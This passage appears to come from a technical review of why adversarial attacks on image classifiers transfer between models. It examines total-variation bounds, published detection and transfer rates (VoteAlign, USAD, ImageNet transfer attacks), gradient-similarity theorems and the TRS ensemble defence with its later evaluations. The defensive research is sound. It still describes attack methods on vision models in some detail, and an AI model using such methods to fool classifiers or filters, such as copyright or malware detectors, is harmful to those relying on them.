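The strongest reply is that in some security settings the original label is the right standard. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knocks over a stop sign or covers it with a picture of another sign. A classifier may describe the new scene correctly, but the car should still have stopped. Similarly, the Stuxnet malware raised the pressure in Iranian uranium centrifuges while replaying old sensor readings to hide the damage. A monitor that correctly classified those readings as normal would still have missed the danger.

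The theorem can apply to such attacks, and when it does, a defender learns that replacing one accurate classifier with another will not help. The input no longer contains the necessary information, so the defender has to get it elsewhere, for example from a map of stop signs or a sensor that the attacker cannot imitate. But the theorem averages over all ordinary inputs, so it guarantees little when stop signs or dangerous readings are rare.

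Many other attackers need to preserve the content. In another example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter in a form viewers can still enjoy. Malware must still do its damage after the attacker disguises it. In these cases κ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Which versions of the bound escape the limit?

Replacing total variation distance with a measure that covers only a collection H of classifiers does not necessarily help. A second bound by Ben-David and colleagues replaces the distance between the input distributions with d, half of the HΔH-divergence, and the labelling difference with λ, the smallest sum of error rates on ordinary and attacked inputs that any single classifier in H achieves. For an attack, this gives 1 − δ ≤ ε + d + λ, so the version of Theorem 6 that uses d can guarantee at most λ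 − ε. If H contains one accurate classifier that the attack rarely fools, λ is small and the guarantee is close to zero or vacuous.

The limit does not apply to the refined bound 1 − δ − Q(D) because this bound concerns only G. Suppose F and G each have a risk of 5%, and 3% of ordinary photographs, including both cats and dogs, fool both classifiers. An attack that replaces every photograph with one of the same species from this 3% preserves the class and always fools both F and G. The attack's total variation distance is 0.97, so Theorem 6 is vacuous, but F and G never disagree on attacked photographs, so the refined bound guarantees that G errs every time. Whether a class-preserving attack transfers depends on whether F and G make the same mistakes on attacked inputs, which their low risk does not determine.

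## How far do real attacks shift the input distribution, and do accurate classifiers share their errors?

Yang and colleagues do not estimate ρ for any attack, so their paper does not show that Theorem 6 applies to any. Other researchers have published detection rates and transfer rates, each of which puts a lower limit on ρ. These limits are above 0.5 for most of the attacks below and above 0.9 for several.

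### Why ρ is hard to estimate

For the four photographs in the earlier example, the total variation distance can be found by counting how often each image occurs in the ordinary and attacked collections, then taking half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies. This method fails for real uploads because two collections of 10,000 ordinary photographs will have hardly any images in common. It would give a distance of about 1 even though both collections come from the same distribution.

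*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) derives how many samples are needed to estimate the L1 distance between two distributions over S possible outcomes. In the worst case, counting how often each outcome occurs requires many more than S samples, and even the best method requires more than about S/ln S. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has about 10^7398 possible versions, so even S/ln S is far too many samples to collect.

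For continuous distributions, Jiao and colleagues cite an even worse result about estimating the error rate of the best possible detector, which is (1 − TV(P, Q))/2. For any estimator and sample size, some pair of distributions makes the estimate wrong by nearly ¼ on average, which corresponds to an error of nearly ½ in the total variation distance. Always guessing a distance of 0.5, without looking at the data, would never be off by more than ½.

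These results cover all distributions, including very strange ones. An estimator could use the structure of photographs, but any upper bound on ρ would then depend on assumptions about the attacked images, which the attacker controls.

Many researchers therefore measure something else. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which describes a defence against attacks, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) because the L1 distance has no unbiased estimator in practice. The MMD depends on a similarity score k for pairs of inputs:

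MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are independent ordinary inputs, and z and z′ are independent attacked ones. If k lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the popular Gaussian score, the total variation distance is at least MMD/√2. A large MMD therefore rules out covertness, but a small one proves nothing, because a change like the earlier 0.001 added to a grey pixel barely affects any similarity score.

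### Three lower bounds

A lower bound is easier, because the gap on any single event provides one.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked photographs and 5% of ordinary ones. The probability of being flagged differs by 0.85 between the two distributions, so ρ is at least 0.85.

Poor transfer also gives a lower bound on ρ. Suppose F and G each have a risk of 5%, and the same attack fools F on 95% of inputs but G on only 30%. F and G must disagree on at least 65% of attacked inputs, and they disagree on at most 10% of ordinary ones, so ρ is at least 0.55. This argument uses Lemma 5 in reverse and works for any two accurate classifiers, even if the attacker used neither as the surrogate.

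The earlier limit on class-preserving attacks, rearranged, gives another bound, ρ ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

| Bound | Lower limit on ρ | Example | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | None |
| Transfer | Disagreement on attacked inputs minus 2ε | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 | None |
| Class | 1 − δ − ε | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | The true class stays the same |

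For the same F, the class bound is always at least as high as the transfer bound, because it subtracts nothing for G. The transfer bound is safer if some attacked images may show a different class. If the class-change rate κ is known, we can subtract it from the class bound.

Each of these bounds applies only to the attack tested. A low value is not evidence that the attack is covert, since a better detector may exist.

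Measured rates also contain sampling error. Michel and Näf (2020) correct for this in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the detector bound, for 95% confidence. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attacked photographs and 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the standard error of the difference is 0.012, and the bound falls from 0.85 to 0.83. The correction assumes large samples and a detector trained on other data.

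Michel and Näf also show that a detector's cutoff matters. In their simulation, an ordinary input consists of 12 independent normally distributed numbers. In the shifted distribution, 1% of inputs have two of those numbers shifted by three standard deviations. A learned detector scored 10,000 inputs from each distribution. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged about half of the inputs from both, so it found no difference. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 shifted-distribution inputs and 13 ordinary ones. The difference in flag rates gives a lower bound of 0.0062, or 0.0047 after the correction, while the true distance is about 0.0097. Michel and Näf also derive the larger correction needed when an experimenter chooses the cutoff after seeing the results.

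### Published detection rates

Some recent detectors are nearly perfect. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) tested their detector on attacks against CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the image within the attack radius after each one. The radius was 3/255 in the max norm, so each pixel value could change by at most three brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

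Wan and Yang trained the detector, which uses CLIP's internal features, on 8,000 other pairs of ordinary and attacked photographs from ImageNet. It flagged all but one of 3,066 successful attacks and only 27 of 100,000 ordinary photographs, so the two rates differ by more than 0.999. Allowing for sampling error in both rates, ρ is at least about 0.998.

This figure covers only successful attacks on images that CLIP had labelled correctly, but ρ is defined over all 5,000 images that the experiment started with. Even if the detector flagged none of the other 1,934, it would flag 61% of the total, so ρ is at least 0.61. The true value is probably much closer to 1, because the attack would make similar changes to the remaining images.

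Wan and Yang ran several detectors on the same attacked images. The table shows results for four of them against PGD with 40 steps and APGD-DLR, a PGD variant with a different loss.

| Detector | False alarms | PGD caught | Bound on ρ | APGD-DLR caught | Bound on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.80% | 0.14 | 53.91% | 0.54 |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.55% | 0.76 | 18.55% | 0.18 |
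| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 0.95 | 59.08% | 0.59 |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | over 0.99 | 99.48% | 0.99 |

Judged by CSR alone, APGD-DLR might have seemed fairly covert. VoteAlign had an advantage because its training data included PGD attacks at the same radius. That advantage is acceptable here because total variation distance concerns the best detector for the attack in question, though it would be unfair in a comparison of defences against unknown attacks.

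Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. In one test from *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), PGD with a radius of 8/255 made a network misclassify every attacked image. Adding a detector with a 5% false-positive rate raised the share of attacks handled correctly from 0% to 99.27%. Since the network alone classified none of them correctly, the detector must have caught that 99.27%, so ρ is at least 0.94.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives a different measure, the AUROC. This is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. It is not a difference between two rates, but it does imply a bound. If the distance is ρ, the true-positive rate is at most ρ above the false-positive rate at every cutoff. The area under the curve of one rate against the other is then at most 1 − (1 − ρ)²/2, and therefore

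ρ ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 network | AUROC | Bound on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 | 0.81 |
| AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks | 0.972 | 0.76 |
| Square, which needs no gradients | 0.888 | 0.53 |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 0.880 | 0.51 |

The lower values for Square and FGSM may reflect this detector more than the attacks.

### Tests on batches

A two-sample test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of ordinary ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test on two observations. A network's features for attacked images spread out differently from those for ordinary images, and they also change differently when random noise is added to the image. The test sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling images between the batch and the reference set and checking how large the difference becomes by chance, which keeps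 the false alarm rate at 5%.

On CIFAR-10, with PGD at a radius of 4/255, the test detected every batch of ten attacked images in 1,000 repetitions. SAMMD, an earlier test based on the MMD, detected 29.2% of batches of ten and 83.2% of batches of 50. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the MMD, which responds mainly to a shift in the average of the features and much less to a change in their spread.

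A detection rate for batches bounds ρ only indirectly, through the earlier upper bound on the batch distance. For a batch of n independent images, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate is at most 1 − (1 − ρ)^n. If n = 10 and this difference is 0.95, ρ must be at least 0.26. The same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.03 for SAMMD. Even 0.26 is well below the bounds from single images, because we can't tell from a perfect result on ten images whether one would have been enough.

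Zhou and colleagues also mixed attacked and ordinary images in batches of 50. The test raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 of the images were attacked, and 35% of the time when 10 were. With 10 attacked images, the comparison of spread alone raised an alarm 78% of the time.

They point out that such a test detects any change in distribution, including harmless ones. If the reference photographs came from one website and the attacked ones from another, part of the measured distance would come from the difference between the websites. Estimating ρ fairly requires ordinary and attacked images from the same source.

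### A hypothesis about shared errors

In Theorem 6, transfer follows from low risk and covertness. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had examined the hypothesis that if two models both have low error and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, then examples made for one will work on the other. This hypothesis has no covertness condition. If it were always true, keeping a model secret would not protect it unless it could also withstand white-box attacks.

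Some of their measurements support the hypothesis. For two neural networks trained on MNIST digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image in which a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 5 fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random perturbations of length 5 that combined such directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

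They also measured the distance between decision boundaries. Starting from a test image, they moved in a fixed direction until each model changed its output, and compared the two distances. They used three kinds of direction:

- towards the nearest test image of another class
- towards an adversarial example for the first model
- towards a random point that the first model puts in another class

For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. Training the second network to resist attacks widened the gap to 0.63. An attack of length 5 crosses both boundaries in either case. The main exception was the support vector machine, a simpler classifier, which produced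 much larger gaps in adversarial directions when it was the surrogate.

These measurements complement Lemma 5, which does not limit the distance between boundaries.

Tramèr and colleagues then built a counterexample from handwritten 3s and 7s. On the original images, attacks transferred more than 60% of the time between a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values. Both models were over 98% accurate. They then allowed negative pixel values and changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

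The product of the two pixels now reveals the digit. The quadratic model can use this product, but the linear model can't, so the two learn different things from the same images. A standard gradient attack fools only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fools only the quadratic one, so the hypothesis is false in general.

The counterexample does not contradict Theorem 6, because the sign attack has a total variation distance of 1: a 3 whose central pixels have the same sign never occurs in the ordinary data. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real data set behaves this way.

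In another experiment, they moved normal 3s and 7s a distance of 4 toward the other class's average, without using any particular model. The digits remained easy to read. The linear model's error rate rose from 1.8% to 61%, and a convolutional network's rose from 0.1% to 24%. The transfer bound gives ρ ≥ 0.35, and the class bound gives ρ ≥ 0.59.

### Transfer rates on ImageNet

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, compared 23 transfer attacks with plain PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks all labelled correctly. ResNet-50, one of the four, was the surrogate, and the perturbation radius was 16/255. The targets included the other three, networks trained on attacked images to resist such attacks, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

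The table lists the error rates of four targets and the resulting bounds on ρ. The transfer bound uses whichever two targets give the highest value, and the class bound uses DenseNet-121.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | Network trained to resist attacks | Transfer bound | Class bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 22.2% | | |
| PGD | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
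| DI (random resizing) | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 22.9% | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| IAA (redesigned surrogate) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 50.2% | 23.0% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| CDA (image generator) | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 26.0% | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| RFA∞ (surrogate trained to resist attacks) | 77.7% | 66.0% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 0.12 | 0.78 |

The vision transformer is nearly as accurate as DenseNet-121 on the ordinary photographs, but PGD causes it to misclassify images about a quarter as often. Accurate classifiers therefore share many errors under some attacks and few under others. PGD does not raise the resistant network's error rate.

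For four of the five attacks, the transfer bound puts ρ above 0.5 without any assumption about true classes. RFA∞ has a low transfer bound because it works about equally well on all the targets, as a covert attack would. But it fools DenseNet-121 on 77.7% of images that the network had labelled correctly, so it can't be covert unless it changes the true class of many of them.

Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks that modify the surrogate and found that more accurate surrogates produced attacks that transferred less often. IAA's modified surrogate labelled only 34.9% of ordinary images correctly, but its attacks had the highest transfer rate to DenseNet-121, 99.5%. SGM's surrogate labelled all of the images correctly, and its attacks had the lowest rate, 90.3%. This suggests that low risk isn't the main cause of transfer, although five attacks are few and they differ in other ways too.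 Still, with a surrogate risk of 65.1%, Theorem 6 could guarantee a transfer rate of at most 34.9% for IAA, so it can't explain a rate of 99.5%.

### Stealth and transfer

Zhao and colleagues also compared how visible the attacks were, which earlier evaluations had mostly judged by attack radius alone. All the attacks had the same radius, but the transfer attacks altered the images more noticeably than PGD did on nearly all of the five image-quality measures.

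The Fréchet inception distance (FID) comes closest to measuring a shift in distribution. It compares the average and spread of a network's features between two sets of images. A higher FID means a larger shift in those features, but it doesn't give a bound on ρ.

| Attack | FID | Success on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34 | 21.2% |
| RFA∞ | 60 | 73.3% |
| DI | 66 | 36.9% |
| IAA | 145 | 50.2% |
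| CDA | 1,099 | 82.1% |

Apart from RFA∞, the attacks that shift the features more also transfer better. This is consistent with Theorem 6, because covertness is only one of the conditions that together are sufficient for transfer. But this pattern suggests that covertness is not what makes these attacks transfer.

CDA shifts the input distribution so much that a network's own output reveals the attack. Before the attack, one network classified all 5,000 images correctly, and no class had more than five images, so it labelled at most 0.1% of them "harp". After the attack, it labelled almost all of them "harp". This difference shows that ρ is close to 1, without the need to train a detector.

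Many targeted attacks have the same weakness. If an attack makes F output a chosen label t on 95% of inputs, and F normally outputs t on 1%, then ρ is at least 0.94. Such an attack can be covert only if t is already a very common label or the attacker varies t to match the usual mix of labels.

### Attacks that follow the data distribution

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, gave an explanation of transfer that is nearly the reverse of Theorem 6. Different models tend to agree on images that resemble their training data and to have trouble with images that don't, so an untargeted attack should transfer better if it pushes an image away from the distribution of its class. A targeted attack should pull the image towards the distribution of the target class.

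The gradient of a class's probability density shows which small changes would make an image more or less typical of the class. This gradient is unknown, so the researchers adjusted the surrogate until its gradient approximated that of the density. Their attacks beat the previous best method by up to 40% in some cases. By the measure of a standard detector of unusual images, the untargeted version moved images further from the ordinary data than PGD did, so higher transfer again came with less covertness.

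With a large radius of 32/255, the targeted version added visible features of corn to a picture of a tree frog. If such an attack went far enough, the image would show corn, so its true class would change. Theorem 6 can guarantee transfer for attacks that change the true class, but only if they are covert. Turning every photograph into corn would not be covert, because ordinary photographs rarely show corn.

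A more recent attack generates new images instead of altering existing ones. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) train an image generator on several photographs of one object, such as a particular corgi. The attack then looks for images that still show the corgi, perhaps in a new pose or place, but the surrogate assigns to a chosen wrong class. They argue that a varied collection of views leaves much more room for such images than a single photograph does.

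Zhang and colleagues tested 26 objects with 30 target classes each, or 780 combinations. The attack made the surrogate, ResNet-50, output the chosen class 97.82% of the time, compared with 59.23% for a version that starts from a single photograph. Transfer succeeded much less often, even though they required only that the chosen class be among the target model's five most likely labels. The success rate was 4.0% to 11.5% on five standard networks and 3.7% to 6.4% on three networks trained to resist attacks.

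Those rates come from an "aggressive" version, which generates ten images for each combination and favours the one that the surrogate assigns to the target class with the highest confidence. A "conservative" version favours the successful image with the lowest confidence. In a user study of whether the images still showed the original object, the conservative version scored 0.97 and the aggressive one 0.88. But the more faithful images again transferred less, and the conservative version's transfer rate to the standard networks was only 1.3% to 3.9%.

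The attack is not covert, even though its images look natural and come close to real photographs on most automatic measures of quality. ResNet-50 gives one of the 30 target labels to at least 97.82% of the attacked images. If ordinary photographs receive ImageNet's 1,000 labels about equally often, it gives one of those 30 labels to only about 3% of them, so ρ is at least about 0.95.

Making the images more realistic would not remove this problem for an attack that preserves the true class, because the class bound applies even if every attacked image is an unaltered photograph.

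## Can gradients and smoothness bound transfer instead?

Theorem 6 requires a covert attack, and the usual gradient attacks are far from covert. The main theorems of Yang and colleagues require only that the attack radius R be small in the Euclidean norm. They compare how the losses of F and G respond to a small change in a single input, so they do not depend on the distribution of attacked inputs.

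### How gradients affect transfer

The loss gradient ∇ℓ_F(x, y) points in the direction in which F's loss for the label y rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The cosine similarity of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the attacker moves x a distance R along F's gradient. If G's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

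R × (length of G's gradient) × (cosine similarity).

For R = 0.5, a gradient of length 2 and a similarity of 0.6, the rise is 0.6. An attacker with white-box access to G would follow G's own gradient and achieve a rise of 1. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives two factors from this formula and adds a third:

- The size of the target's gradients limits how much any small attack can achieve.
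- The cosine similarity is the share of that limit that the transferred attack achieves.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss is its variance when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same data. If it is high, the attack may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only in this one surrogate.

The paper's experiments fit this account well. On handwritten 8s and 9s with a Euclidean radius of 1, the ratio of black-box to white-box error correlated at 0.91 with the average cosine similarity across pairs of classifiers. More strongly regularized surrogates, which have simpler and more stable losses, also transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Smaller gradients went with lower vulnerability within each type of classifier, but not always across types, since a logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all and was not the most vulnerable.

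The formula assumes that the loss is linear, which real losses are not. Smoothness limits the error. A classifier F is β-smooth if, for every label y and all inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖∇ℓ_F(x₁, y) − ∇ℓ_F(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A smaller β means a smoother classifier, and if β is 0, the gradient is the same everywhere. The linear prediction is wrong by at most βR²/2 over a distance R.

Without smoothness, the gradient at x may reveal little about the loss a short distance away. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two jagged decision boundaries that run close together but are perpendicular almost everywhere. The gradients look unrelated, yet an attack that crosses one boundary usually crosses the other.

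### A lower bound on transfer

Theorem 1 concerns a targeted attack that makes F output the label t with probability at least 1 − α. Both classifiers are β-smooth, with risks ε_F and ε_G. The theorem bounds transferability, which requires both classifiers to be right before the attack and to output t after it:

transferability ≥ (1 − α) − (ε_F + ε_G) − [R(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + R) − [R(1 − α)/(c_G + R)] × √(2 − 2S_min).

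S_min is the lowest cosine similarity between the two loss gradients over all inputs and labels. It is the only term that compares the gradients of F and G. The other two constants are

c_F = max over x of [min_k ℓ_F(A(x), k) − ℓ_F(x, t) + βR²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, t)‖,

c_G = min over x of [min_k ℓ_G(A(x), k) − ℓ_G(x, t) − βR²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, t)‖.

Here min_k is the smallest loss over all labels k, which is the loss of the label the classifier outputs. These ratios are usually negative. Without the minus sign, each is roughly the distance the attack must move x against the gradient before t becomes the output. So c_F describes the input on which the surrogate is easiest to fool, and c_G describes the input on which the target is hardest to fool.

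The proof has four steps.

1. By the union bound, transferability is at least 1 − ε_F − ε_G − α − Pr(G(A(x)) ≠ t), so only the last probability still needs a limit.
2. A Taylor expansion writes the loss after the attack as the linear prediction plus an error of at most βR²/2. Since the attack rarely fails on F, the component of the perturbation along F's gradient exceeds c_F with probability at most α.
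3. Two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity S have tips √(2 − 2S) apart. The perturbation's components along the two gradients therefore differ by at most R√(2 − 2S_min), which gives a similar limit for G.
4. This limits the average component along G's gradient. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a value a with probability at most m/a. Applied to the component plus R, it limits how often the component exceeds c_G, which must happen whenever the attack fails on G.

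Identical classifiers are a simple test, because every attack that fools F then also fools G. Their gradients are the same, so S_min is 1 and the square root is 0. Also, c_F is at least c_G, because c_F is a maximum with a positive smoothness term and c_G is a minimum with a negative one. If c_G + R is positive, then

[R(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + R)
≥ [R(1 + α) + c_G(1 − α)]/(c_G + R)
= (1 − α) + 2αR/(c_G + R).

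Subtracting this from (1 − α) − 2ε, where ε is the common risk, leaves at most −2ε − 2αR/(c_G + R), so the bound is never above zero. For α = ε = 0.05, the true transferability is at least 90%, but the theorem guarantees nothing. The same algebra applies to the untargeted-attack version in the paper's appendix.

For two different classifiers, the bound is positive if c_G + R is positive and

(1 − α)(c_G − c_F) > 2αR + (ε_F + ε_G)(c_G + R) + (1 − α)R√(2 − 2S_min).

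So c_G must be larger than c_F, which roughly means that the target is easier to fool on its hardest input than the surrogate is on its easiest. For example, with R = 1, α = 0, c_F = −0.9, c_G = −0.1 and risks of 5%, the theorem guarantees a transferability of 79% if S_min is 1, 29% if it is 0.9, and almost nothing if it is 0.75. A single input with perpendicular gradients makes this guarantee vacuous.

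The theorem also omits the condition c_G + R > 0, which Markov's inequality requires. With R = 1, α = 0, no risk, c_F = −0.5, c_G = −1.5 and S_min = 1, the printed formula implies a probability of at least 200%.

### An upper bound on transfer

Theorem 2 limits transfer from above. It adds the assumption that no loss gradient of either classifier is longer than B. If the denominator is positive, then

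transferability ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − RB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βR²].

S_max is the highest cosine similarity over all inputs and labels. The numerator adds the average losses of F and G on ordinary inputs with their true labels. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either classifier gives to the target label t on any input.

For an attack to transfer, it must make the true label's loss higher than t's loss on both classifiers. But one perturbation cannot align fully with two different gradients. At best it points halfway between them, so its component along at least one of them is at most R√((1 + S_max)/2), where the square root is the cosine of half the angle. That classifier's loss for the true label can rise only by a limited amount, so for the attack to transfer, the loss must already have been at least as large as the denominator. Markov's inequality limits how often that happens for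 each classifier, and adding the two limits gives the theorem.

For average losses of 0.05 each, ℓ_min = 3, RB = 0.5 and βR² = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Highest similarity S_max | Denominator | Transferability at most |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposite) | 2.40 | 4.2% |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 2.05 | 4.9% |
| 1 (no restriction) | 1.90 | 5.3% |

Making the gradients perpendicular lowers the limit by less than half a percentage point. Nearly all of the protection comes from the other constants, and these already make the attack fail on F. Moving x a distance R can lower t's loss by at most RB and raise the true label's loss by at most RB. If F outputs t after the attack, its original loss for the true label was therefore at least ℓ_min − 2RB. By Markov's inequality,

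Pr(F(A(x)) = t) ≤ ξ_F/(ℓ_min − 2RB) = 0.05/2 = 2.5%.

An attack that succeeds on at most 2.5% of inputs cannot transfer on more than 2.5%. This simpler bound is tighter than all three values in the table and does not use G, the angle or the smoothness. When S_max is 0, with these average losses and the same RB and βR², no choice of ℓ_min makes Theorem 2 both informative and tighter than the simpler bound.

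The condition on ℓ_min is also very strong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss for t is −ln(confidence in t), so ℓ_min = 3 means neither classifier gives t a confidence above 5% on any input, including real photographs of class t. On a ten-label task such as CIFAR-10, some label always has a confidence of at least 10%, so these classifiers would never output t, and attacks targeting t could never succeed.

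The untargeted version is more reasonable because it takes the minimum only over ordinary inputs and wrong labels, but a single confident mistake on an ordinary photograph still brings ℓ_min close to zero and makes the condition fail. The minimum could leave out such mistakes, since the proof concerns only inputs that both classifiers label correctly. But a photograph on which a classifier barely prefers the right label to one wrong label would still bring ℓ_min down to about ln 2, or 0.69. That is too low for the example with perpendicular gradients, where the condition requires more than 0.95.

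### The TRS ensemble

Yang and colleagues argued from the two theorems that an ensemble needs both dissimilar gradients and smooth members. Their training loss is the average cross-entropy loss of the members plus, averaged over all pairs F and G,

λ_a × |cosine similarity of ∇ℓ_F and ∇ℓ_G| + λ_b × max(‖∇ℓ_F(x′)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x′)‖).

The weights λ_a and λ_b set the strength of the two penalties. The absolute value favors perpendicular gradients over opposite ones, which would make the members contradict each other. The maximum is over points x′ near the training image x, and the training program searches for it with a few gradient steps. Because β is hard to control directly, this "smoothness" term penalizes the length of the gradients instead. The researchers expected shorter gradients to make the members smoother.

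They trained ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared TRS with six other methods under eight white-box attacks. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, with perturbation radii measured in the max norm. GAL penalizes similar gradients, ADP diversifies the confidences members give to wrong labels, and DVERGE trains each member on examples built from the weaknesses of the others.

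| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, radius 0.01 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.02 | MNIST, radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% | 28.8% |
| Similarity term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity term, gradient length penalized only at x | 15.7% | 0.5% | 30.2% |
| Smoothness term only | – | 13.8% | 80.7% |
| TRS, both terms | 50.5% | 15.1% | 85.1% |

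The smoothness term accounts for most of the robustness, and adding the similarity term helps a little. The simpler bound would suggest this pattern, since small gradients make each member harder to fool whatever the angle between the members' gradients. The failure of the similarity term alone was easy to miss with a weak attack. Under single-step FGSM at a radius of 0.02, the ensemble trained with only that term still labelled 56.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 44.2% for TRS.

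TRS was less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than a plain ensemble (86.7% compared with 94.1%), and one pass through the training data took almost four times as long as with DVERGE. It was also weaker against white-box attacks than adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Under PGD at a radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ensemble kept 88.4% of its correct answers, while TRS alone kept about 58%. Adding the TRS penalties to adversarial training raised the 88.4% to 90.7%.

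### Later tests of TRS

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, later tested several ensemble defences, including TRS, and found that earlier attacks had made them look stronger than they were. When the members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel out, so the gradient of the ensemble's overall loss is a poor guide for an attack. Averaging the members' confidences can also hide useful gradients. The MORA attack weights each member at every step according to how easy it is to fool, and can succeed even while most members are still right. It reduced the robustness of most of the defences to zero or nearly zero on CIFAR-10 within a radius of 0.02.

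*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports on three ResNet-20 networks trained with the public TRS code. Attacks on one network often failed on the others, as intended, but no network was robust on its own. The researchers then combined the three into a classifier that picks one at random for each input. An attack designed for such classifiers was much more effective than a standard one, so low transfer between the networks had again made the classifier look more robust than it was.

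Two other groups tested TRS against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks and networks differ, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful.

| Test | Defence | Ordinary images | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, radius 0.05 | Plain ensemble | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| | TRS | 86.7% | 45.5% |
| *PubDef* (2023) | TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| | TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
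| *LOTOS* (2024) | Plain ensemble | 95.3% | 30.3% |
| | TRS | 94.4% | 30.8% |
| | TRS with LOTOS | 92.7% | 41.5% |

In the *PubDef* experiments, a single adversarially trained network outperformed every ensemble. The *LOTOS* experiments, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), used larger ResNet-18 networks, and TRS had almost no advantage over a plain ensemble. The comparison may be unfair to TRS, because the experiments used its default settings without tuning. TRS reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point there, compared with more than seven in the original experiments, so the penalties probably had much less effect. With another architecture, DLA, TRS raised accuracy under attack from 26.7% to 31.2%.

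### Does smoothness make attacks transfer more?

Theorem 1 gives a reason to worry about smoothness, because a smaller β raises its lower bound on transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments when they limited how much each layer of a network could amplify a change in its input. Individual networks became more robust, but attacks that did fool one network became more likely to fool another.

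They offer their own bound as an explanation. If both losses change by at most L per unit of distance, then the average losses of F and G on attacked inputs differ by at most 2LR plus their difference on ordinary inputs. A small L therefore keeps the two classifiers' losses close under attack. Like Lemma 5, the bound doesn't determine whether both classifiers are fooled or both are right, so it cannot explain the higher transfer rate on its own.

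The effect matters most for large ensembles. In another of their CIFAR-10 tests, one ordinary network labelled 16.1% of attacked images correctly, and an ensemble of nine labelled 17.0% correctly. Limiting the layers raised these figures to 26.2% and 27.5%, but adding more networks still barely helped. Their method, LOTOS, also makes corresponding layers in different networks sensitive to different directions, and an ensemble of nine using it reached 45.1%.

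An attacker faces a similar trade-off when choosing a surrogate. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's. As the training radius grows, smoothness at first improves quickly while similarity falls only slightly, so attacks transfer better. At larger radii, smoothness stops improving but similarity keeps falling, so transfer gets worse.

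### Do flat maxima help?

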